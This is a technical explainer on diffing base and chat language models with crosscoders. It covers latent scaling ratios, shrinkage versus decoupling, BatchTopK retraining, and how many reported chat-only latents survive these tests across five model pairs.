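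The test ignores tokens where the base model has the concept but the latent doesn't fire. In the earlier example of partial overlap, a chat-only latent fired on 80 tokens, and the base model had the concept on 60 of these and on 20 others. The ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, which correctly shows that the latent is largely shared. It would be the same no matter how many other tokens the base model had the concept on.

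### Separating decoupling from shrinkage

A high ν shows that the base model has the latent's direction but not why the latent has so short a base decoder vector. Since decoupling leaves the concept in the base reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error, Minder and colleagues repeat both fits on each of these parts, using these targets for model m (base or chat):

```
for νr:   y  =  ĥ_m
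for νε:   y  =  h_m  −  ( Σ_{k≠j} f_k d_k,m  +  c_m )
```

The reconstruction ratio νr is the base scale divided by the chat scale for the first target, and the error ratio νε is the same ratio for the second. The sum in the second target leaves out the suspect latent j. If it were included, the chat model's error would contain almost nothing of a well-reconstructed concept, and the denominator of νε would be close to zero. Leaving it out keeps the latent's whole contribution in the chat target, so the chat scale should be about 1.

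Nobody needs to rebuild the reconstruction once for every latent. The closed form is linear in its target, so the error scale follows from the other two:

```
β_ε,m  =  β_m  −  β_r,m  +  ( d · d_j,m ) / ‖d‖²
```

The last term adds back the latent's own contribution, which is 1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model when the latent's base decoder vector has length zero. In that case, the base scale is the sum of its reconstruction and error parts. The table applies this to the worked example, assuming that the crosscoder reconstructs the concept perfectly in the chat model.

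| What other latents reconstruct of the base model's 0.8 | νr | νε | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.56 | Complete shrinkage |
| All of it | 0.56 | 0 | Latent decoupling |
| 0.55, leaving 0.25 in the error | 0.39 | 0.18 | Some of each |

Minder and colleagues class a chat-only latent as chat-specific if νr is below 0.5 and νε is below 0.2. The latent in the last row meets both conditions, although its overall ratio, ν, is still 0.56. In this idealised setting, a latent could meet both with a ν of almost 0.7, provided the concept is split between the reconstruction and the error. It would therefore help to report ν alongside the results of the two-part rule.

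The formula also shows that a short base decoder vector raises νε by itself. If a latent has a Δnorm of 0.9 and its two decoder vectors point the same way, the last term is 0.2, which reaches the νε cut-off even if the base model's error contains nothing of the concept. The term is smaller if the vectors point in different directions. Latent 72073 in the L1 crosscoder fires when a user's request needs reinterpreting. It has a Δnorm of 0.903 but a νε of only 0.05, so its base decoder vector probably points mostly in a different direction from the other one.

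### Signs in the printed formulas

Two of the printed definitions would give wrong results if someone copied them into code. In the error targets, Minder and colleagues print the decoder's constant with a plus sign and no brackets:

```
printed:    h_m  −  Σ_{k≠j} f_k d_k,m  +  c_m
intended:   h_m  −  ( Σ_{k≠j} f_k d_k,m  +  c_m )
```

Their main text defines the error as the activations minus the reconstruction, and the reconstruction includes the constant. The constant should therefore be subtracted, and the brackets are probably just missing. Taken literally, the printed version adds 2c_m to every target, which changes the scale by

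```
2 (d · c_m) Σ_i f_i  /  ( ‖d‖² Σ_i f_i² )
```

If the latent has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, and d · c_m is 0.25 in both models, both scales rise by 0.5. A latent whose concept is absent from the base model then has a base scale of 0.5, a chat scale of 1.5 and a νε of 0.33, so it fails the test. The shift is smaller for latents with large activations. A chat error scale far from 1 suggests this kind of mistake if the crosscoder reconstructs the latent well.

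The glossary has a more obvious mistake. It defines the base error as h_chat − h_base and the chat error as h_base − h_chat. These are differences between the models, not reconstruction errors. Since each is the negative of the other, fitting to them would give a ratio of −1 for every latent. The definitions in the main text are the ones to implement.

### Calibration and cut-offs

In theory, both ratios should be near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for a shared one. In practice, Minder and colleagues find that νr is usually above zero even for chat-specific latents, because other latents interact with them. So they run the same fits on the crosscoder's shared latents and check whether a suspect latent's νr falls within their normal range. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 18 per cent of the chat-only latents fall inside the central 95 per cent of the shared distribution. Because the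 shared latents come from the same pair of models, this comparison also accounts for any difference in overall activation scale.

Calibration shows what a shared latent looks like, but it does not fix the point at which a latent stops being chat-specific. Published work uses several cut-offs:

| Rule | Use |
|---|---|
| νr below 0.5 and νε below 0.2 | Chat-specific latents in Minder and colleagues |
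| ν above 0.6 | False findings in their comparison of five model pairs |
| ν at or below 0.3 | "Chat-only" latents in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* |
| ν below 0.3, or below 0.6 | Two sets of latents in the same post's tests of behaviour |

The blog post uses "chat-only" to describe a latent's scaling ratio, while the papers use it to describe decoder norms. The post also applies latent scaling to dictionaries trained on one model or on the difference between two, where there is no pair of decoder norms to compare.

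None of these numbers follows from the algebra. A cut-off of 0.3 admits a latent even if the base model represents its concept at full strength on 30 per cent of the relevant tokens, and a cut-off of 0.6 raises that to 60 per cent. A looser limit for νr than for νε makes sense because interactions between latents affect the reconstruction more than the error, but there is no particular reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4.

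Some interesting latents lie near the boundary. Latent 51408 in the L1 crosscoder fires on sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer, such as a question about the model's view of war. Minder and colleagues list it in a table of interpretable chat-specific latents, although its νr of 0.59 fails their rule and its νε of 0.197 only just passes. They acknowledge that its ratios are not especially low and say they found it earlier in the analysis. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also count the latents with both ratios below a threshold, using a range of thresholds. This is probably worth doing in any comparison of two crosscoders, because a count at a single threshold can favour one of them by accident.

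Raising the Δnorm cut-off is not a substitute for the test. Minder and colleagues looked up the Δnorm ranks of the 100 latents with the lowest νε in the L1 crosscoder and found little relation between the two measures. Latent 72073, an extreme case, has the 54th lowest νε of the 3,176 chat-only latents but ranks 3,143rd by Δnorm, so a slightly stricter cut-off would have discarded it.

### Negative scales

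Least squares can also give a negative scale when the target tends to point away from the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires, for example because another latent has overshot. Minder and colleagues remove latents with a negative base scale before their analysis. In the L1 crosscoder, this affects 46 latents in the reconstruction fit and one in the error fit. These latents typically have low maximum activations, and scaling them improves the fit only slightly. The researchers suspect they are artifacts of complex interactions between latents.

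Minder and colleagues report no negative base scales for the crosscoder they retrained with BatchTopK. But in their table of 15 interpretable latents from that crosscoder, 13 have a negative νε, with values as low as −0.10. The chat scale in the error fit should be close to 1, so a negative ratio should mean a negative base scale. Perhaps they ignored very small negative values, or applied the filter only to the reconstruction fit.

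It is safer to treat a small negative value such as −0.02 as zero. A latent for requests for harmful instructions has a νε of −0.01, which is almost exactly the ideal result, yet a filter that rejects all negative values would discard it. The table ranks latents by the absolute value of the ratio, which also treats small negative values as close to zero. Large negative values deserve a closer look. So does any latent whose chat scale is near or below zero, because its ratio is then meaningless.

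### The check against reconstruction error

To verify that the ratios reflect a real contribution, Minder and colleagues measured how much each scaled latent reduces the mean squared error (MSE):

```
improvement  =  ( MSE_original − MSE_scaled ) / MSE_original
```

They divided the improvement for the base model by the improvement for the chat model. In the L1 crosscoder, this ratio correlated strongly with νr and νε, and they take this as validation of the method.

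But most of this agreement follows from the way least squares works. If MSE_original is the error with the latent's scale set to zero, the best β reduces the total squared error by β²‖d‖² Σ f_i². The latent's activations and decoder vector are the same in both fits, so they cancel when we divide one improvement by the other:

```
improvement_base / improvement_chat  =  ν²  ×  ( Σ_i ‖y_i,chat‖² / Σ_i ‖y_i,base‖² )
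```

For νr, the factor in brackets is the same for every latent if all the fits use the same tokens. The ratio of improvements is then a constant times νr squared, so a strong correlation is guaranteed for positive ratios. For νε, the factor changes slightly because each target leaves out a different latent. The check is useful for catching coding errors, but it is weak evidence that a low ratio identifies a concept the base model lacks.

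According to the formula, if the two targets have the same total size, a ν of 0.56 means the latent is 31 per cent as useful for reconstructing the base model as for the chat model, and a ν of 0.3 means it is only 9 per cent as useful.

### Tokens and computing time

Minder and colleagues fitted the scales for Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens of web and chat text, but used only 10 million for Llama 3.1 8B to save computation. The smaller sample matters most for rare latents. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires about 500 times in the larger sample but only about 100 times in the smaller one. Strong activations count for more, so a few of those tokens may largely determine the result. Latents that barely fire have no reliable ratio, and Minder and colleagues exclude them from their analyses.

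They estimate that fitting the scales takes six hours per crosscoder on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Collecting activations takes another eight hours per model, so testing somebody else's crosscoder from scratch would take about 22 hours at the same scale. These figures are for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the researchers estimate that Llama 3.1 8B would take 150 to 200 per cent more. Training one crosscoder took ten hours on an A100, an older chip. Testing a dictionary therefore takes about as much compute as training it, which is a modest amount if the alternative is to interpret hundreds of spurious latents by hand.

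The closed form needs little memory. For each latent, a program stores only the running sum of f_i² and the running sums of f_i (d · y_i) for each model's activations and reconstructions. It can update these sums one batch at a time and then discard the activations. With an L0 of about 100, only about 100 of the 73,728 latents need an update on any token.

### What the ratio cannot settle

Each fit includes only one latent, so it also picks up anything else that lies partly in the same direction on the same tokens. Suppose a latent represents a concept that has strength 1 in the chat model and is absent from the base model. Both models also have a second concept, active on all the same tokens, with strength 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the latent's direction. This second concept adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to both scales, so the ratio of base to chat is 0.6 / 1.6, or about 0.38, instead of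 0. The latent would pass a cut-off of 0.5 but fail one of 0.3.

Overlap can also make a shared concept look less shared. If the base model has the concept at strength 0.8 and the second concept has a cosine similarity of −0.3, the scales are 0.2 and 0.4, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

The decoder bias c_m has a similar effect. The target for νr includes this bias, so a latent whose direction overlaps with it gets a higher base scale, whatever concept the latent represents. This may explain some of the non-zero νr values among chat-specific latents. Subtracting the bias from the reconstruction before the fit would remove this effect, but the results would no longer be comparable with the published cut-offs.

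Latent scaling fits each latent separately, although the usual statistical remedy for correlated variables is to fit them all at once. If a concept has a chat-only latent and a matching base-only latent, a joint fit to the base model can attribute the concept entirely to the base-only one. The chat-only latent would then get a scale of zero and pass the test, despite being a clear case of decoupling. Separate fits detect the decoupling because they leave out the base-only latent.

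A low ratio is also evidence only about the direction the chat model uses. If the base model represents the same concept equally strongly, but in a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the chat decoder vector, the ratio is 0.4. If the two directions are orthogonal, the ratio is zero. Latent scaling can therefore show that the base model has a supposedly exclusive direction, subject to the overlaps above, but a latent that passes the test may still represent a concept that the base model represents differently.

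## Retraining with BatchTopK

Latent scaling finds spurious latents after training, but a different training objective can stop most of them from forming. The L1 penalty penalises the size of activations as a proxy for limiting how many latents are active at once. Training can't penalise the number of active latents by gradient descent because that number stays the same when an activation changes slightly, so it has no useful gradient. BatchTopK limits the number directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the method for single-model autoencoders, and Minder and colleagues adapted it to crosscoders.

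### The algorithm

The encoder and the two decoders stay as they were. For a batch of n tokens, one training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the activation f_ij of every latent j on every token i.
2. Score each activation by multiplying it by the latent's summed decoder norms.
3. Keep the n × k activations with the highest scores in the whole batch and set the rest to zero.
4. Reconstruct both models' activations from the ones that remain, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

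```
score:   v_ij  =  f_ij × ( ‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖ )

Loss  =  ½ ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖  +  ½ ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖  +  α L_aux
```

The score is the quantity that the L1 loss penalises, but BatchTopK uses it only to rank latents. It includes the decoder norms because otherwise doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vectors would raise its rank without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose a batch has two tokens and k is 2, so there are four slots. The table gives the scores of four latents.

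| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The four highest scores are 9, 6, 5 and 4, so three latents are active on the first token and one on the second. An older rule, TopK, keeps exactly k latents on every token, so it would drop the 5 and keep the 2. Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token in a trained BatchTopK autoencoder ranged from one to more than 80. Minder and colleagues' main text and their team's blog post both loosely describe the method as picking the top k latents for each input, but the paper's formal definition ranks scores across the whole batch.

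A latent that never reaches the top n × k gets no training signal from the reconstruction, so it could stay inactive permanently. The auxiliary loss L_aux is meant to revive such "dead" latents. It penalises the mismatch between the error left by the active latents and a reconstruction of that error from only the top 512 dead ones. Its weight α is typically 1/32.

After training, the analyst replaces ranking by batch with a fixed threshold θ, so that a token's active latents don't depend on the other text in the batch. To set θ, the analyst records the lowest score that survived in each training batch (4 in the example) and averages these values. A latent counts as active wherever its score exceeds θ. This gives about k latents per token on text like the training data, but the number may differ on other text.

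### Why the base decoder vector no longer shrinks to zero

In the one-concept model of shrinkage, the L1 loss subtracts λ/2 from the concept's strength in each model and sets negative results to zero. Without the L1 penalty, the loss contains only the reconstruction errors, which are smallest when the latent writes the concept's true strength into each model. The table compares the two objectives for a chat strength of 1.0 and a λ of 0.4.

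| True base strength | L1: base norm ÷ chat norm | L1: Δnorm | BatchTopK: base norm ÷ chat norm | BatchTopK: Δnorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The concept in the second row loses its chat-only label. The concept in the first row keeps the label because its base strength of 0.15 is less than a fifth of its chat strength. However, its base decoder vector is no longer zero. So even after retraining, a chat-only label means the concept is much weaker in the base model, not necessarily absent.

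BatchTopK also discards weak activations, but it applies a single cut-off to the two models together. Suppose the cut-off θ is 0.5. A concept with strengths of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model has a combined strength of 1.15, so the latent stays active and contributes to both reconstructions. A concept with strengths of 0.2 and 0.15 totals only 0.35 and drops out of both. The crosscoder then fails to represent the concept on that token, but it doesn't attribute it to the wrong model.

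Some of a shared concept can still end up in the base model's error. In the earlier example, the base model has the concept on only 15 of a latent's 100 tokens, so a single base norm cannot fit both those tokens and the other 85. The norm that minimizes squared error is 0.15 of full strength instead of zero, which still leaves most of the concept unreconstructed on the 15 tokens. Minder and colleagues accordingly describe the change as reducing complete shrinkage.

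### Breaking the tie behind decoupling

The L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for a chat-only and base-only pair that writes the same concept. Under BatchTopK, the pair takes two of the batch's n × k slots instead of one, which leaves one fewer for other concepts. The pair is also more likely to fall below the cut-off. If the concept has a strength of 3 in each model, the shared latent scores 6 and each member of the pair scores 3, so a cut-off of 4 keeps the shared latent and drops both members of the pair.

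When the two models use the concept on partly different text, the accurate solution needs three latents (shared, chat-only and base-only), while the misleading one needs only two. The third latent frees slots but takes up a place in the dictionary. How many slots it frees depends on the overlap:

| Tokens with the concept in both models / chat only / base only | Slots used by three latents | Slots used by two latents | Slots freed by the third latent |
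|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 / 49 / 49 | 100 | 102 | 2 |

Minder and colleagues say that BatchTopK will favor the three-latent solution, but note that dictionary capacity is a limiting factor. The third latent is worth adding only if the slots it frees reduce the error by more than a latent for a different concept would. That is plausible in the first row and very unlikely in the last. However, the chat-only latent in the last row is nearly correct, since the base model lacks the concept on 49 of the 51 tokens where that latent fires. If the two models use the concept on exactly the same tokens, there is no trade-off, because one shared latent needs fewer slots and dictionary places than a pair.

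Training may also fail to find the three-latent solution even when that solution has the lower loss, because the encoder still cannot reliably detect that a concept is present in both models at once.

Minder and colleagues searched the retrained Gemma crosscoder for twins like the 109 pairs in the L1 version. They found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent with a Δnorm below 0.6. This search was wider than the L1 one because it also covered many shared latents. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. The retrained crosscoder has only 134 chat-only latents, and at the L1 crosscoder's rate of about 3.4 per cent, four or five of them would have had a twin.

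### The built-in advantage of shared latents

A shared latent uses one slot but reduces the error of both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model, for a total of 1.2. It will get a slot ahead of an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 on only one model.

The scoring rule makes this advantage larger than the loss alone would. It adds up strengths, whereas the squared error that a latent removes depends on the squares of those strengths. If we read the numbers in the example as strengths instead of reductions in loss, the two measures disagree:

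| | Strength in base, chat | Summed-norm score | Concatenated-norm score | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared latent | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Exclusive latent | 0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When one slot is left, the standard rule can keep a shared latent even though an exclusive latent would remove more squared error. If the exclusive latent has strength 1.0, the rule keeps the shared latent whenever its strength in each model is above 0.5, but the shared latent removes more squared error only when that strength is above 0.71.

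The concatenated-norm score comes from the first of two variants that Minder and colleagues tried. It multiplies the activation by the joint norm of the two decoder vectors instead of the sum of their norms. In an L1 penalty, the joint norm favours shared latents because it penalises them less. In a ranking, it puts them at a disadvantage because a smaller norm gives a lower score. It also ranks latents by the squared error they remove, at least in this simple case where each latent writes exactly the right amount. But the variant yielded no more chat-specific latents than the standard rule, so the extra advantage that shared latents get from summing the norms does not seem to limit the number of chat-specific ones.

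The second variant removes the advantage entirely. It ranks latents separately for each model, by the activation times that model's decoder norm, and gives each model its own budget of k. Minder and colleagues hoped this would reveal chat-specific latents that shared ones had crowded out. It produced more chat-only latents, but these were more affected by decoupling, and the number that passed the scaling test did not rise.

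Counting slots suggests why. Take a concept with a strength of 3 in both models again:

| | One shared latent | Chat-only and base-only pair |
|---|---|---|
| Slots under the standard rule | 1 | 2 |
| Slots in the base budget, ranked separately | 1 | 1 |
| Slots in the chat budget, ranked separately | 1 | 1 |

With separate budgets, the pair uses no more of either budget than the shared latent does, so the two options tie, as they do under the L1 loss. The standard rule's advantage for shared latents therefore also suppresses false findings. A spurious latent represents a concept that both models have, so a shared latent could always replace it, with a higher score and fewer slots. No shared latent can replace the latent for a concept that only the chat model has, so that latent competes only with latents for other concepts. It may still lose, which is why Kassem and colleagues blame the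 bias toward shared latents for missed differences after narrow fine-tuning.

### Training settings

For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues trained both crosscoders on the output of layer 13 of 26. This is `model.layers[13]` in code, the fourteenth block because numbering starts at zero. Each crosscoder has 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the layer's activations, and was trained on the data twice. They describe the data as "100M tokens" from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat, "respectively". This most naturally means 100 million tokens from each source, though it could mean 100 million in total.

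Each latent starts with the same weights for both models, and the decoder starts as the transpose of the encoder. Every latent therefore begins with a Δnorm of 0.5 and can look exclusive to one model only after training moves it away from that value. The initial norm of these vectors was 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues found this setting crucial for convergence and recommend tuning it. The best value depends on the model, since Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.3 with BatchTopK.

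For the Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder, k also started at 1,000 and fell to 200 over the first 5,000 steps. The higher k early on lets more latents receive a training signal. Minder and colleagues recommend this schedule to prevent dead latents. For the Llama models, they also replaced several chat-template markers with ordinary single tokens such as "####", because some of the markers had very different embeddings.

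BatchTopK makes crosscoders easier to compare at equal sparsity, because k sets the average number of active latents (L0) during training. With L1, the analyst has to find a penalty weight that gives the right L0. The L1 crosscoder for Llama 3.2 1B ended with an L0 of 110, while its BatchTopK counterpart used a k of 100, a mismatch that slightly favours L1. Minder and colleagues judged the L1 crosscoder too expensive to retrain.

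### Reconstruction quality

BatchTopK explained more of the variance in all three comparisons of base and chat models. The figures are for held-out text.

| Activations | L0 of the L1 crosscoder | Variance explained, L1 | k for BatchTopK | Variance explained, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | about 100 | 83.6% | 100 | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | about 100 | 84.9% | 100 | 87.0% |
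| Llama 3.2 1B, both models | 110 | 76.5% | 100 | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both models | 201 | 76.6% | 200 | 81.5% |

For the Llama pairs, the unexplained variance falls by about a fifth. Some gain is expected from the algebra, since the L1 penalty makes every latent's contribution to the reconstruction too small. In Gemma, the gain is about twice as large for the base model as for the chat model, but on the training text the two gains are almost equal, at 6.6 and 6.2 percentage points. The difference is therefore poor evidence that base concepts had shrunk to zero under L1.

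Nor does a higher figure show that the crosscoder assigns concepts to the right model, since decoupling does not worsen the reconstruction.

### Other versions of the rule

Later crosscoders differ in how they use BatchTopK. Jiralerspong and Bricken, like Kassem et al., average the outputs of the two encoders and apply BatchTopK to the result. In Kassem et al.'s formula as written, the ranking ignores decoder norms, so a latent could improve its rank by raising its activations and shortening its decoder vectors. Their printed loss also includes a separate sparsity term. If that term penalises decoder norms, it brings back the pressure that BatchTopK is meant to remove.

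Chaudhari and colleagues combine the summed-norm score with a group of latents that must have the same decoder vector for both models. Their crosscoder explains about 87 per cent of the variance. Their description of the shared group includes L1 penalties, but it is unclear whether the final version kept them. Judging a published comparison therefore requires checking the scoring rule and the full loss, not just the name BatchTopK.

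The blog post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* says that other rules for limiting the number of active latents, such as TopK or JumpReLU, would "probably" give similar results. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and its training loss adds a fixed penalty for every active latent, regardless of how strongly it activates. Neither rule penalises decoder norms, and under both a pair of latents counts twice as much as one shared latent, so the arguments about shrinkage and decoupling should apply to them too.

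For crosscoders, however, this is still a conjecture, since Minder and colleagues tested only BatchTopK and the two variants above. Bussmann and colleagues compared all three rules, but on autoencoders for a single model, where there is no question of which model has a concept. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues also measured how much worse the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations. By that measure, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on Gemma only at k = 16, the smallest value they tried.

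## How many reported latents survive the test

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder for each of five pairs of models, then applied latent scaling. In the L1 crosscoders, between half and nearly all of the model-only latents were spurious. In the BatchTopK crosscoders, at most 13.4 per cent were spurious, but these crosscoders had very few model-only latents, and none for two of the pairs.

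### Five model pairs

Three of the pairs are a base model and its chat version: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the other two, the starting model was already fine-tuned, and the comparison covers a further, narrower round of training. Meditron3-Gemma2-2B is a medical version of the Gemma chat model. Nvidia made Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B by giving a small DeepSeek reasoning model a long run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples.

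For the two narrow pairs, the crosscoders trained on 50 million tokens of chat plus text from the new domain, which was 39 million tokens of medical data for Meditron and 50 million tokens of mathematical reasoning for Nemotron. All four crosscoders had an L0 of about 100.

The table counts latents on the fine-tuned side with a Δnorm of at least 0.9. A latent counts as false if its scaling ratio ν is above 0.6.

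| Fine-tuned model | L1: model-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: model-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Meditron (medical) | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | none to test |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | none to test |

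The L1 results are worst where fine-tuning was narrowest. This is likely because related models share many concepts, and the L1 penalty makes some of them look exclusive to one model. A narrow fine-tune adds few new concepts, so these false findings make up nearly the whole list. Someone auditing the reasoning model with its L1 crosscoder would have had to read 59 latents, only one of which passes even this lenient test.

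Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0.0 per cent for BatchTopK on the two narrow pairs, but this is zero out of zero, so it shows only that the crosscoder produced no false latents. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B is much less certain than the one for Gemma, because with 2 false latents out of 17 a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 34 per cent.

Subtracting the false findings for Gemma leaves 1,044 latents under L1 and 133 under BatchTopK. An analyst who uses only the norm cut-off will therefore get a short, mostly reliable list from a BatchTopK crosscoder and a long, mostly unreliable one from an L1 crosscoder, though the L1 list contains more latents worth reading.

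### How survival depends on the cut-off

Minder and colleagues also counted the latents for which the reconstruction ratio νr and the error ratio νε both fall below a common threshold.

| Fine-tuned model | Crosscoder | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | L1 | 13 | 201 | 982 | 2,970 |
| | BatchTopK | 301 | 979 | 2,035 | 3,269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | L1 | 234 | 765 | 1,594 | 2,440 |
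| | BatchTopK | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 | 2,848 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | L1 | 24 | 236 | 790 | 1,330 |
| | BatchTopK | 137 | 517 | 1,109 | 1,990 |
| Meditron (medical) | L1 | 7 | 21 | 35 | 204 |
| | BatchTopK | 13 | 55 | 158 | 529 |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | L1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 2 | 22 | 127 |

Of Gemma's 3,176 L1 latents, 0.4 per cent pass at a threshold of 0.2, 6 per cent at 0.4, 31 per cent at 0.6 and 94 per cent at 0.8, so the number that survive depends heavily on the threshold chosen. BatchTopK has at least as many passing latents as L1 at every threshold in every pair, but the size of its lead varies widely. At 0.2, it has 23 times as many as L1 for Gemma and only 1.6 times as many for Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma result, which is quoted most often, is also the most favourable to BatchTopK.

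The two-part rule for chat-specific latents (νr below 0.5 and νε below 0.2) is stricter than the 0.6 cut-off used for the false rates. Minder and colleagues say that most L1 chat-only latents in Gemma fail it and most BatchTopK ones pass. Their tables of interpretable latents allow a closer estimate because they give each latent's rank on both ratios. In the L1 crosscoder, a latent with a νε of 0.197 ranks 404th of the 3,176 on that ratio, so only about 400 latents meet the νε condition. At most about 13 per cent can therefore meet both conditions, compared with the 33 per cent implied by the false rate.

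In the same calculation for BatchTopK, a latent with a νr of 0.43 ranks 131st of the 134, and one with a νε of −0.10 ranks 128th by absolute value. At least 125 of the 134 (93 per cent) must therefore meet both conditions. The stricter rule makes the L1 crosscoder look much worse but barely changes the result for BatchTopK.

### Which latents the counts cover

For the Gemma comparison, Minder and colleagues describe taking the 3,176 L1 chat-only latents and the same number of BatchTopK latents, those with the highest Δnorm. A count from that second group could not exceed 3,176, yet the table has 3,269 BatchTopK latents below 0.8. The other pairs have the same problem:

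| Fine-tuned model | L1 model-only latents (size of a matched group) | BatchTopK latents below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 3,269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 2,848 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,990 |
| Meditron (medical) | 246 | 529 |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 127 |

The BatchTopK counts must therefore come from a larger group. The whole dictionary is the simplest candidate, though the paper doesn't specify the group. The L1 counts never exceed the number of L1 model-only latents. For Llama 3.1 8B, the count below 0.8 is 2,440 out of a possible 2,442, so the number of model-only latents seems to limit the count. If the L1 counts cover only model-only latents and the BatchTopK counts cover the whole dictionary, the table counts BatchTopK latents from a larger pool.

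This probably does not change which crosscoder does better on Gemma. Minder and colleagues also plot a comparison of the two groups of 3,176 latents, and more BatchTopK latents survive at every threshold there too. But the true gap may be smaller than 301 to 13. The L1 crosscoder very likely has good latents just below the norm cut-off, since latent 72073, which has the 54th lowest νε, ranks only 33 places above it.

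The false rates don't match the threshold counts either. Removing the false findings from Llama 3.1 8B's L1 latents leaves 1,232, but 1,594 have both ratios below 0.6. Three of the other pairs show a similar excess. The paper's text describes "false" as a νr above 0.6, but the excess would then be impossible if both counts covered the same latents. It is possible if "false" refers to the overall ratio ν, as the table's heading suggests. A latent with a νr of 0.5 and a νε of 0.3 passes both conditions at 0.6, but its overall ratio can be as high as 0.8. Readers who need an exact figure can recompute it from the statistics for each latent, which Minder and colleagues have released with the crosscoders.

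### Survivors below the norm cut-off

Far more BatchTopK latents pass the scaling test than the norm cut-off selects, whichever group the counts cover. In Gemma, 979 have both ratios below 0.4, and at most 134 of these can have a Δnorm of 0.9 or more. Based on the ranks, only about 50 of the 134 chat-only latents have a νr below 0.2, so at least 250 of the 301 latents that pass at that threshold are below the norm cut-off. In the medical model, all 55 latents that pass at 0.4 are below it.

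Part of the reason is that BatchTopK rarely produces a very short base decoder vector. The highest Δnorm in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder is 0.953, so even the most one-sided latent has a base vector about 9 per cent as long as its chat vector. Nearly 2,000 latents in the L1 crosscoder score higher. A cut-off of 0.97, equivalent to the one Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use, would select no chat-side latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder.

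Many of the BatchTopK latents are also close to the cut-off. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.918 reduces the number of chat-only latents from 134 to about 47, and lowering it slightly would presumably add many. The figure of 134 is therefore weak evidence of how many concepts chat-tuning introduced.

Direction matters as well as length, because a latent's own base vector adds the norm ratio times the cosine similarity of its two decoder vectors to both ratios. Suppose the base vector is half as long as the chat vector, for a Δnorm of 0.75:

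| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | Contribution to each ratio | Effect at a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | Fails, unless something cancels it |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | Borderline |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Can pass |

A latent can therefore pass the test with a fairly long base vector, provided that vector points in a different direction from the chat vector. When such a latent fires, the crosscoder adds one vector to its reconstruction of the base model's activations and a different one to its reconstruction of the chat model's. Δnorm measures only length, so it cannot identify these latents. It would be sensible to run latent scaling on the whole dictionary, or at least on the several thousand latents with the highest Δnorm, instead of only on those above 0.9.

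### Norms as a proxy under BatchTopK

Even so, Minder and colleagues conclude that Δnorm is a valid proxy for chat-specificity in the BatchTopK crosscoder. They report Pearson correlations of Δnorm with νr (0.73) and νε (0.87). They print both as positive numbers, although the ratios should fall as Δnorm rises. In the L1 crosscoder, Δnorm and νε showed little relation.

The higher of the two correlations is less informative. When a crosscoder has no penalty on norms, training adjusts the length of the base vector until the latent's activation can explain no more of the base model's error. The base error scale then contains only the latent's own contribution, so for a latent whose two vectors point the same way, νε is roughly the norm ratio, 2 × (1 − Δnorm). A strong correlation is evidence that complete shrinkage, which breaks this link under L1, is gone. It isn't separate evidence that the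 norm identifies concepts the base model lacks.

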